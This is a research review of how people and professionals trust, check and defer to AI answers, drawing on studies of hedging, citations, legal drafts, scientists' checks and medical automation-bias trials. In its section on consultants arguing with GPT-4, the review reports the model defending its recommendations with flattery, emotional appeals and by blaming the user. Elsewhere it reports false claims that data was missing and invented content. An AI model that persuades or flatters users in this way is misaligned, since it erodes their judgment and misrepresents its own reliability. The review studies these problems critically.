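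| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong one | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

Nobody in the study accepted these wrong answers. The last row combines reliance on geography questions with errors on exam questions, and assumes people would rely on right and wrong answers equally. The row is still useful for comparing languages.

GPT-4o hedged 59% of its Japanese answers but only about 4% of its English ones. The extra hedging does not necessarily make Japanese readers safer, because the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on one in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so they may see a hedge as a weaker sign that the speaker is unsure. Members of a profession that hedges routinely might read an AI's hedges in a similar way, but the study did not test this.

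Confident wording was also a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when its wording was confident, but two Llama models were about equally accurate regardless of how confident their wording was.

### Explanations, contradictions and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) examines what else affects reliance. The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Participants wanted explanations and sources, and they became suspicious when an answer contradicted itself. The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each person answered eight hard questions with two options, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water, after seeing an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with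 an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. The last two columns apply the signal detection formulas to those averages.

| Theta's answer came with | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
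| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Sensitivity is negative in the first two rows because participants agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the differences between rows matter more than the values themselves.

Explanations mainly made participants more willing to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone raised sensitivity by almost 0.5 and barely changed the criterion. Adding an explanation to the sources brought back much of the agreement with wrong answers.

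When answers had an explanation but no source, participants also rated the justification about equally for wrong and right answers, at about 5.5 on a seven-point scale. They were less likely to want to ask a follow-up question when an explanation was present. For wrong answers without sources, the share who wanted to ask one fell from 65% to 28%. An explanation could therefore keep a user from asking the question that would have exposed the error.

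Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put the share at roughly half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations were inconsistent and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions arose naturally, in only three questions, and those questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Kim and colleagues note that contradictions may have little effect if they are hard to detect. Specialists could have a clear advantage here, since some contradictions are visible only to a reader who understands the terms.

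Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one in all four tasks that offered them. When the AI's answer was wrong but came with sources, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't. People who click may be more careful, so clicking may not account for all of this difference. Most of those who clicked still answered incorrectly, although the sources tended to be accurate and relevant.

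### Citations that nobody opens

Sources may help readers who use them, but their mere presence can also raise trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants were given citations to relevant web pages, while others were given pages the system had found for someone else's questions.

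Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones did. Five citations did not raise trust significantly more than one.

The system got each answer from ChatGPT before searching the web for pages that matched it. Even a relevant citation was therefore not the source of the answer, although the cited page might still have supported it.

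Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (about 10%), where checking meant holding the mouse over the citation number to see the web address. They trusted the answers they checked less than those they didn't, perhaps because checking lowered their trust or because they were already doubtful. When participants checked random citations, they rated their trust in the answers at 7.55 on average, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. This suggests that irrelevant citations raise trust only when people don't check them. The experiment did not score the answers for accuracy, so it did not measure whether participants trusted the right ones.

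Whether naming a source raises trust also depends on the type of question. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed participants pairs of answers, one objectively better than the other, before and after adding different kinds of explanation. Participants did not always trust the better answer more. Naming the source raised trust more than the other explanations did, but only for factual or technical questions, and participants largely ignored it for subjective ones. Professionals mostly ask factual and technical questions, so citations may influence them especially.

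Starting an answer with an expression of doubt might prompt more people to check its sources. In a pilot with only six participants, Sohn, Hong and Park (2025, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*) found that participants opened 70% of sources when the answer started this way and 30% when it didn't.

### Technical style and trained readers

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found, in an experiment with more than 200 participants, that wrong answers explained in an expert's style kept most of the trust that people gave to right ones.

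An expert manner involves more than technical terms, and hardly any study of AI answers has varied jargon while holding the content fixed. Hosking and colleagues came fairly close by instructing models to use either complex language and technical terms, as an expert would, or simple words. Workers rated the complex answers slightly higher for quality but did not report significantly fewer factual errors in them. They may therefore have liked the technical style without taking it as a sign of accuracy. By the researchers' own count, the complex answers did contain fewer errors, so the instruction changed the content as well as the style.

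In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants judged research summaries that a person or a language model might have written. Some took technical depth as a sign of authenticity, while others found it a barrier. One complained that text from a language model "brings too many specific terms". A few treated logical flow as a sign of credibility when they didn't know who wrote the text.

Most participants in each of these experiments were lay people, and the researchers often chose questions that participants would be unable to answer alone. The effects of length, explanations and citations may therefore be smaller for specialists judging facts they know well.

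*Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how lay people and researchers responded to generic claims, such as "the drug reduces pain", and past-tense reports, such as "the drug reduced pain". A generic claim implies that the result holds widely, while a past-tense report leaves open whether it applies beyond the people studied. Psychologists and biomedical researchers found generic claims less credible than lay people did, and they favoured the past tense more strongly. Scientists from other fields did not differ from lay people, which suggests that the caution comes from particular kinds of training. The study did not examine jargon or AI answers.

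The study asked two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate the same statements. Both rated generic claims as more credible than lay people did. If a developer used models like these in place of human raters during preference training, the training could reward generic claims that psychologists and biomedical researchers would view with suspicion.

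## How professionals check and dispute AI answers

A rating records a reader's opinion at one moment, but a professional making a decision can also look up claims she doubts, or tell the chatbot it is wrong and see how it replies. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from small studies that observed people at work. These studies give a good picture of what professionals check, but none varied an answer's wording while keeping its content fixed.

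### First impressions

Poland's National Appeal Chamber rules on disputes over public contracts. Lawyers who want to join it must pass an exam that includes drafting a judgment on a set case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues gave this exam to three language models. Unlike human candidates, the models could search statutes and earlier rulings. The team submitted each model's first draft uncorrected, and the official jury marked the drafts by its usual standards.

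The drafts looked right at first. GPT-4.1's draft resembled a real judgment closely enough that it could have passed for a lawyer's work, and Karp and colleagues report that even the jury initially had an impression of legal validity.

The jury changed its mind after reading the answers closely. GPT-4.1's answer raised a legal problem that was not in the case, confused the content of a bid with its supporting documents, and quoted earlier rulings that had little to do with the dispute. Claude 4 Sonnet's answer cited articles that do not exist. The answer from Bielik, a smaller Polish model, mostly repeated provisions from the case file without interpreting them.

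Karp and colleagues also had another model, GPT-4o, mark the drafts against the jury's criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Draft by | Jury: use of law (out of 30) | Jury: language and style (out of 10) | Jury: total (out of 100) | GPT-4o: total (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 7 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 7 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 85 |

The pass mark was 50, but the jury would have disqualified all three drafts for fundamental errors whatever their scores. GPT-4o gave each draft 28 out of 30 points for its use of law, while the jury gave them none. Its language and style scores for the two stronger drafts differed from the jury's by only one point. A professional who used a second model to check the first would have learned very little in this case.

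The paper describes the jury's first impression but gives no ratings from before the close reading, so we can't tell how strong the impression was or how many jurors shared it. It seems to have come more from format and tone than from rich legal vocabulary, since the jury gave GPT-4.1 only 3 out of 5 for terminology and found its reasoning hard to follow.

The examiners' marking scheme also reserved 90 of the 100 points for substance, so they had to examine the law and the facts whatever they thought of the prose. A lawyer who needs a draft by the evening has no such requirement, and the jury worried that inexperienced lawyers would accept flawed arguments. Newer models probably cite the law more accurately than these did, which would make errors rarer but not necessarily easier to see.

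### What scientists check on their own

In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge AI answers to questions about the scientists' own papers, because few readers know a text better than its author.

In the first phase, two experienced scientists wrote 68 questions about nine of their own papers on aeroacoustics and materials testing. Working with a model developer, a specialist in human-computer interaction and a third scientist, they then sorted the faults in the AI's answers into 20 error patterns in seven groups: wrong answers, invented content, omissions, misread questions, failures to combine sources, poor formatting, and technical failures such as not finding the relevant passage.

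The scientists and the developer noticed different faults in the same answers. Of the 49 kinds of fault they first noted, 20 were noted by both, 15 only by the scientists, and 14 only by the developer. When one question asked how engineers had tested a microphone array before putting it into service, the developer marked the answer as short on detail, while the scientist saw that it left out the main early test, which had taught the engineers most of what they learned about improving the array.

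Some errors would be hard for an outsider to question because they were phrased in technical language. When asked about "BVI noise", the system expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem", but it stands for "Blade Vortex Interaction", a source of helicopter noise. The system then discussed the wrong type of sound source in terms consistent with its mistake. A reader who knew some mathematics but no aeroacoustics would have found the terms familiar.

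In the second phase, ten other scientists from NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions. They read the answers for the first time in a two-hour session, thinking aloud and noting any faults. Then they checked the answers using 34 questions based on the error list. The table shows how many of the ten noticed some of the errors at each stage.

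| Error | Noticed unaided | Found with the 34 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right general idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Contradicted itself | 5 | 0 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented all or part of a citation | 1 | 8 |

The scientists were good at catching substantive errors without help. All of them compared the answers with their papers. One asked what a diffractive optic is and was told that it changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. The scientist objected that these are other processes and that a diffractive optic works by diffraction, as its name indicates. When the same scientist asked how such optics are made, the answer described their properties and uses mostly accurately but didn't explain how they are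 made.

Citations were the main exception. Only one scientist in ten deliberately checked whether they were correct, and one noticed a false detail only because it was in the scientist's own name. After the 34 questions drew attention to citations, eight scientists found errors in them according to the paper's table, but its text identifies only five.

This pattern fits the idea that expertise protects people from errors about the specific facts they know. An author remembers what her paper found, so she would probably notice a misstated result, but she is unlikely to remember the page numbers or digital identifier of a paper she cited ten years ago, so she could miss a false one. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest two other reasons: the scientists may not have known that language models invent citations, and checking bibliographic details is laborious when time is short. The study can't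 distinguish between these explanations, but any of them could apply to other professionals.

The scientists also liked it when the system admitted what it could not do. One called it "a very virtuous response" when the system said it could not read the figures and gave no estimate. But such admissions can be false. The system told another scientist that the paper did not give certain numerical results, when they were in a table on page 8. An author can easily catch that mistake, but someone who has not read the paper may stop looking for the results.

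The counts show how many scientists noticed a kind of error at least once, not what share of the errors they caught. Every scientist did the unaided reading first, so they might have noticed more errors on a second reading even without the extra questions. But a second reading would not easily explain why the gain was so concentrated in citations. The system used Mixtral 8x7B, a small model from 2023, which made more and cruder mistakes than current models would. Those frequent mistakes may also have made the scientists more careful, so they might check a more accurate model's answers less closely.

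### When checking becomes tiring

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, report that three scientists grew tired when they applied 34 evaluation questions to answers from four chatbots. Tired readers may rely on how an answer looks. The study had three rounds, in which the chatbots answered ten questions on ambiguous real events, seven on everyday problems and six about things that did not exist.

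The evaluators tended to take length, formal structure and the number of references as signs of quality. They often gave good scores to answers with irrelevant or inaccessible sources. They also wanted more detail than the questions required, and seldom complained about irrelevant additions in a chatbot's answer. One question was about what had changed under a new UNESCO charter on AI education, but no such charter exists. Gemini correctly identified the charter as nonexistent, then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators objected.

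The evaluators disagreed considerably. When one chatbot was asked to plan a journey by public transport, one evaluator gave it the lowest score for relevance because it had not provided a train timetable. Another made a similar complaint but gave it a middling score, and the third gave it full marks without comment. Evaluators also confused criteria, for example by marking an answer down on correctness because they wanted more depth.

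Oliveira and colleagues conclude that reliance on surface features grew as the tasks became denser, but their design can't establish this. The evaluators were all members of the research team. The team changed the type of question and the rating form between rounds, and the number of questions fell each time. The team also had to leave source credibility out of the first round's analysis because of a mistake in pasting citations into the materials, so there is no baseline for judging whether reliance on citations increased.

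The habit is better supported than the trend, because larger experiments by Steyvers and by Ding found that longer explanations and citations raised lay users' trust. Oliveira's evaluators were researchers in communication and technology, not specialists in the health services, transport rules and other subjects they had to judge, so they resemble professionals working outside their field more than experts within it.

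### Arguing with the chatbot

Telling a chatbot it seems wrong takes less effort than opening a source. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) did this with GPT-4. The consultants analysed a fictional company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment. The researchers logged the consultants' prompts and classified the persuasive techniques in GPT-4's replies.

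Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the replies went through three stages as the consultants pushed harder. At first, the replies added statistics and other information to support the original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and transparency, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further questions, the replies combined a wider range of appeals to credibility, logic and the relationship with the user.

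One AI reply apologized for "the confusion" but then blamed the user, saying "it seems you did not provide any financial data". Others told consultants that their assessment was right, or used "we" as if the decision were joint. According to a summary of *Validating LLM Output?*, the researchers' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review, large amounts of unrequested data could also overwhelm users and lead them to override their expert judgment.

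In the apixaban case, a similar reply might thank the pharmacist for raising an important point, cite three trials and repeat that one patient characteristic is enough for the lower dose. She would then have three more claims to check and still not have seen the drug label.

Published accounts give different sizes for the study. Walsh, writing for the business school where one of the researchers teaches, reports 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. A related study of how BCG staff divide work with AI also had 244 participants, who chose among three brands of a fictional company, according to MIT Sloan. Most likely, 244 people took part in the experiment and 72 of them tried to validate GPT-4's answers. The 4,339 prompts may then come from the whole group, since the researchers' own article in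 Fortune (2026) mentions nearly 5,000 interactions among the 244.

The educational technologist Stephen Downes (2026) is unimpressed by the study. He points out that GPT-4 is a model from 2023 and doubts that the business case has a correct answer. He writes that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor's judgment, and that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer. Walsh writes that GPT-4 defended its suggestions even when they were wrong, but if the case has no clear answer, it is hard to say when the model should have revised them.

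The lack of a control group is at least as serious. To measure the effect of the persuasive replies, researchers would have to randomly assign consultants to receive either persuasive or neutral ones, much as randomised trials assign physicians to different AI advice. Walsh's account describes the replies in detail but does not report how many consultants changed their minds because of them. Some may have accepted the recommendation because they ran out of time or came to think it was right.

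A good adviser also defends a right answer when someone challenges it. What the user needs to know is whether the model stands by right answers more often than wrong ones. Bayes' rule again gives the weight that a defence deserves:

odds that the answer is right, given a defence = prior odds × P(defends | right) / P(defends | wrong)

Suppose a model defends 90% of its right answers. If it also defends 90% of its wrong ones, the user learns nothing from its defence. If it defends only 45% of its wrong answers, a defence doubles the odds that the answer is right. The BCG study would be more informative if it reported these two rates.

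Models can also be argued out of correct answers. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) contains conversations in which GPT-4o-mini, a small model, answered correctly, then switched to a false answer after several rounds of misleading argument. When the researchers asked the original question again without the argument, the answer was still different. Persuading a chatbot to change its answer therefore does not show that a professional is right. The researchers selected these conversations as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often this happens.

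Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, asked 16 people to repair faulty queries written in SQL, the standard database query language. Half had used SQL for less than a year, and four had used it for more than six years. They could use ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, on three of the four tasks and only a search engine on the other.

Participants completed 32 of 43 tasks with ChatGPT and 5 of 16 without it, though a completed task did not necessarily have a correct solution. They generally trusted the model, but in nearly three quarters of their prompts they asked for help understanding the query or making limited progress, not for a diagnosis or repair. Some withheld part of the context so they could use ChatGPT as a sounding board without letting it take over the task.

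Unlike the consultants, these participants could run a query on a real database and look at the result, which did not depend on how persuasively ChatGPT had explained the query. That check would not catch every mistake, because a faulty query can return plausible results. The study did not examine how ChatGPT responded to disagreement, so we can't tell from it whether newer models still behave as GPT-4 did with the consultants.

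### When a check is worth the effort

The rule for checking in the first section assumed a check that always works. With p again the chance of an error, L the loss from acting on it and k the cost of checking, a check that catches only a share s of errors is worthwhile when

p × s × L > k, or p > k / (s × L)

A hypothetical consultant has a report containing claims from a chatbot. Looking up a claim takes her 3 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each error she misses means an hour of extra work later. Looking up a claim is therefore worthwhile if its chance of being false is above 3 / (0.8 × 60), or 6.25%. She could instead ask the chatbot whether it is sure, which takes half a minute but catches, say, only 10% of errors. Asking is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.5 / (0.1 × 60), or about 8.3%. Although asking is quicker, it catches so few errors that it is worthwhile only when a claim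 is more likely to be false.

Suppose that 10% of the claims are in fact false. The table shows how much time she can expect to spend.

| | Checking | Extra work later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up every claim | 60 minutes | 24 minutes | 84 minutes |
| Asks the chatbot about every claim | 10 minutes | 108 minutes | 118 minutes |
| Checks nothing | 0 minutes | 120 minutes | 120 minutes |

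She should look up every claim. But if the smooth prose leads her to think that only 4% of the claims are false, she will expect to lose 48 minutes if she checks nothing and about 70 if she looks everything up. Checking nothing is rational given that belief, but on average she will lose 36 minutes more than if she looked everything up. If she used a better model that got only 4% of such claims wrong, she would be right to skip the checks.

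A long, polished answer can affect whether people check it, both by making errors seem less likely and by making them take longer to look for. None of the studies above measured how likely people thought an error was before they decided whether to check, so the first effect is an inference from the earlier evidence that easy reading and confident wording can raise trust. The second effect depends on length. When Oliveira and colleagues asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and Mistral's Le Chat wrote 386. If both answers make claims at the same rate, Gemini's takes about four times as long to check. Eight of the ten NASA scientists complained of wordy answers, and several said that these made the relevant information harder to find.

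Some checks may add less time than people expect. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes an experiment in which adding a deliberate obstacle to the review of AI text could increase accuracy without significantly increasing the time people took.

The NASA scientists lost nothing if they missed an invented page number during a research session, so ignoring the citations may have been a reasonable use of two hours. At work, an error usually causes some loss, but the person who decides whether to check often doesn't bear most of it. If an error loses the consultant one hour and her client ten, she will stop looking claims up once she thinks fewer than 6.25% are false. If she counted only the client's losses, she should keep checking until she thinks fewer than about 0.6% are false.

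## What wrong AI advice does to professional decisions

Unlike observations of professionals checking AI answers, controlled trials can show how much harm a wrong answer does, because the researchers know which advice is wrong. They either planted the errors or used cases with known answers. The trials below measured reliance and not only trust, because the doctors, nurses and radiologists in them had to commit to a diagnosis, a score or a treatment. The results may not carry over to other professions. For instance, a programmer who can run a query may catch wrong advice that a doctor would miss.

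### Automation bias before chatbots

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), Kathleen Mosier and colleagues named it in a 1997 paper on high-tech cockpits and divided it into two kinds of error. A pilot makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, and a commission error when she drops a correct judgment to follow a wrong automated cue. A pharmacist who knew the two-out-of-three rule for apixaban but gave it up after reading the chatbot's version would be making a commission error.

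Linda Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of machines that interpret electrocardiograms and print the result in a few words. Clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases this led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

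Omission errors can be just as serious. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI's prompts. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

People may defer to human advisers in a similar way. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

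### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

The most direct test with a language model is a trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose the patients in six written cases, and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources.

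Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations for six vignettes. The other half received recommendations for the same vignettes, but the researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations. According to the trial's registration, Akhtar and colleagues' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for naming plausible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each, choosing the most likely one and proposing next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice.

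| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six vignettes, but only three contained planted errors, so they dilute the errors' effect. If the errors did not affect physicians' answers on the other three, the unadjusted gaps on the flawed vignettes would be twice as large, at about 23 points for reasoning and 29 for the top diagnosis. The physicians would then still have chosen the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed vignettes, so they would not have followed the AI blindly, but there would have been many extra misdiagnoses. The assumption may be wrong, though, since a physician who noticed one error might have become suspicious of good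 advice too.

The comparison group received ChatGPT's unaltered advice, so the trial measures the difference between wrong advice and right advice. That difference combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help, and we can't separate the two without a group that had no AI advice. If these physicians would have scored 80% without AI, wrong advice lowered their scores by about 7 points and right advice raised them by about 5. If they would have scored 73%, wrong advice did no net harm, and the whole difference came from the help that the other group received.

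The trial also cannot show whether the course reduced the damage, because every participant had taken the course. A later trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to prompt them to be more careful.

### Deference without prose

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists followed wrong AI advice that came with no text, which suggests that fluent wording is not the main reason experts follow wrong advice. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorizing breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

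| Radiologists' experience | Number of readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well with correct suggestions, so experience made a difference mainly when the suggestion was wrong. In those cases, the very experienced readers, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, still gave the wrong category more than half the time. There were only five of them, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

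The system showed readers a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the image, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The heatmap may have made the system's suggestions more convincing, as may the first ten being correct. But the system gave no written explanation, so readers saw nothing like a chatbot's confident paragraphs.

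The figures overstate what would happen in a clinic. Sánchez points out that the AI was simulated, that its 30% error rate in the main set was far above that of systems in use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Like the Pakistani trial, the study also did not compare its readers with radiologists working without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging.

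Other work suggests that experience does not always protect readers. Roy and colleagues cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of an older kind of computer-aided detection. The computer's prompts raised the cancer detection rate by 1.6 percentage points for the weakest readers but lowered it by 14.5 points for the six strongest, who had more correct judgments to lose.

Nurses and physicians judging wounds also followed wrong suggestions. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) showed photographs to 223 nurses and physicians and asked whether moisture had softened the skin around the wound. Participants first judged images on their own, then judged other images with a recommendation from an image-recognition system. In an earlier study, described in Kücking's *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*,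 the researchers told participants about the recommendations but not that some could be wrong.

In the 2026 analysis, the odds of a correct decision were ten times as high with a correct recommendation as with an incorrect one. If participants were right 40% of the time with incorrect advice, for example, an odds ratio of ten would mean they were right 87% of the time with correct advice, which is just over twice as often, not ten times. The correctness of the advice mattered more than how well participants had done alone (odds ratio 2.4), how long they had worked (1.9) or whether they had relevant qualifications (1.4).

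Participants' trust in AI did not significantly predict their accuracy, but trust could still matter. It should help people who receive correct advice and hurt those who receive wrong advice, and these effects could cancel out in an analysis of overall accuracy. For the same reason, Kücking and colleagues found no clear overall benefit or harm from introducing the AI.

A larger study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), did compare wrong advice with no advice. In it, 259 US clinicians treated hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, each treating three patients without AI and then six with it. For 125 of the clinicians, the AI always scored three possible causes from 0 to 100: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

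When the researchers had classed the AI's scores as likely to mislead, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% with it. With AI, they more often gave treatments that patients did not need and withheld treatments that patients needed. About one in nine of the scores in this group was correct, so wrong scores may have lowered accuracy by slightly more than 12 percentage points. But clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could account for part of the drop.

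Wrong advice from a machine can therefore mislead professionals even when it is only a category or a number. Fluent prose could still make the problem worse, but researchers who plant errors in a chatbot's answers during a trial can't attribute all of the resulting mistakes to how well the answers read.

### Trials that change the form of the advice

None of these trials varied only the wording of the advice. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly.

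Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues came closest to testing this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's answers in one of three formats. The standard format gave a diagnosis with little explanation. The second listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The third explained the reasoning for one diagnosis step by step.

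| | Standard | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| GPT-4's (first) diagnosis was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI | 5.0 points (not significant) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 12.2 points |

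The ranges show the difference between answers with correct and incorrect explanations. Wrong step-by-step diagnoses have a single figure instead of a range because all their explanations were incorrect.

Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often after 189 words of reasoning as after a 63-word answer, but far more often when the wrong diagnosis headed a list of five, so length alone can't explain these results. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop looking for other possibilities because the list seems complete, while step-by-step reasoning lets them check how GPT-4 reached its answer.

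The second part of that explanation doesn't fit the data well. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed the AI's correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94%) than when it did not (91%). If they had been checking the reasoning closely, the errors should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis.

GPT-4 also misdiagnosed different patients in different formats. Its first diagnosis was wrong for seven patients in the list format and for four in the step-by-step format. The radiologists might have misdiagnosed some of those seven in the same way without the AI, and the study would have counted those errors as following it. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at patients for whom GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

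The trial shows that the form of an answer can matter to specialists, but it varied the content, length and accuracy of the advice at the same time. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers could give one group a bare diagnosis and another the same diagnosis in a polished paragraph that adds no reasons.

### Signs that doctors defer less

In everyday work, doctors may copy AI advice less than these trials suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA in a trial of 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. PreA interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, then wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, preliminary diagnoses and suggested tests.

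To check whether specialists were adopting PreA's assessments wholesale, Tao and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell the specialists' notes on patients who had used PreA from their notes on patients who had not. It did little better than guessing, with an F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, of 0.57. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plan. The researchers regard this as compelling evidence that the specialists did not simply adopt what PreA wrote.

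That conclusion is too strong. Nobody planted errors in PreA's reports, and if its diagnoses were mostly what specialists would have written anyway, copying them would not show in the notes. The specialists' diagnoses agreed with PreA's in 66.7% of cases and conflicted in at most 5.7%. In the rest, the specialist had recorded nothing to compare. Where a comparison was possible, the two agreed at least 92% of the time.

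Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, and 63 of the 111 named the preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features. The trial is good evidence that PreA did not systematically change what doctors wrote, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong suggestion.

In other trials, physicians seem to have underused a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work on up to six difficult vignettes. All could use conventional resources such as medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4.

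Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the vignettes. After adjustment, it scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources, but the confidence interval is wide (2 to 30 points).

Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure why GPT-4's advantage disappeared when physicians used it, so the result does not show that they saw right answers and rejected them. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas 9 of the 25 physicians with access to GPT-4 had used it at most once before. Some of them may never have obtained its best answer. The scoring also gave no points for findings that a physician left out, which favours a model that writes out every point over a doctor with an hour for six cases.

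Physicians without AI in Goh's trial scored 74%, close to the 73.3% for those who received flawed advice in Pakistan, and the two trials used similar scoring. This doesn't show that the flawed advice did little net harm, because the Pakistan trial had no group without AI and Goh's can't stand in for it. The physicians, their training and the trial conditions differed, and one figure is a median while the other is a mean.

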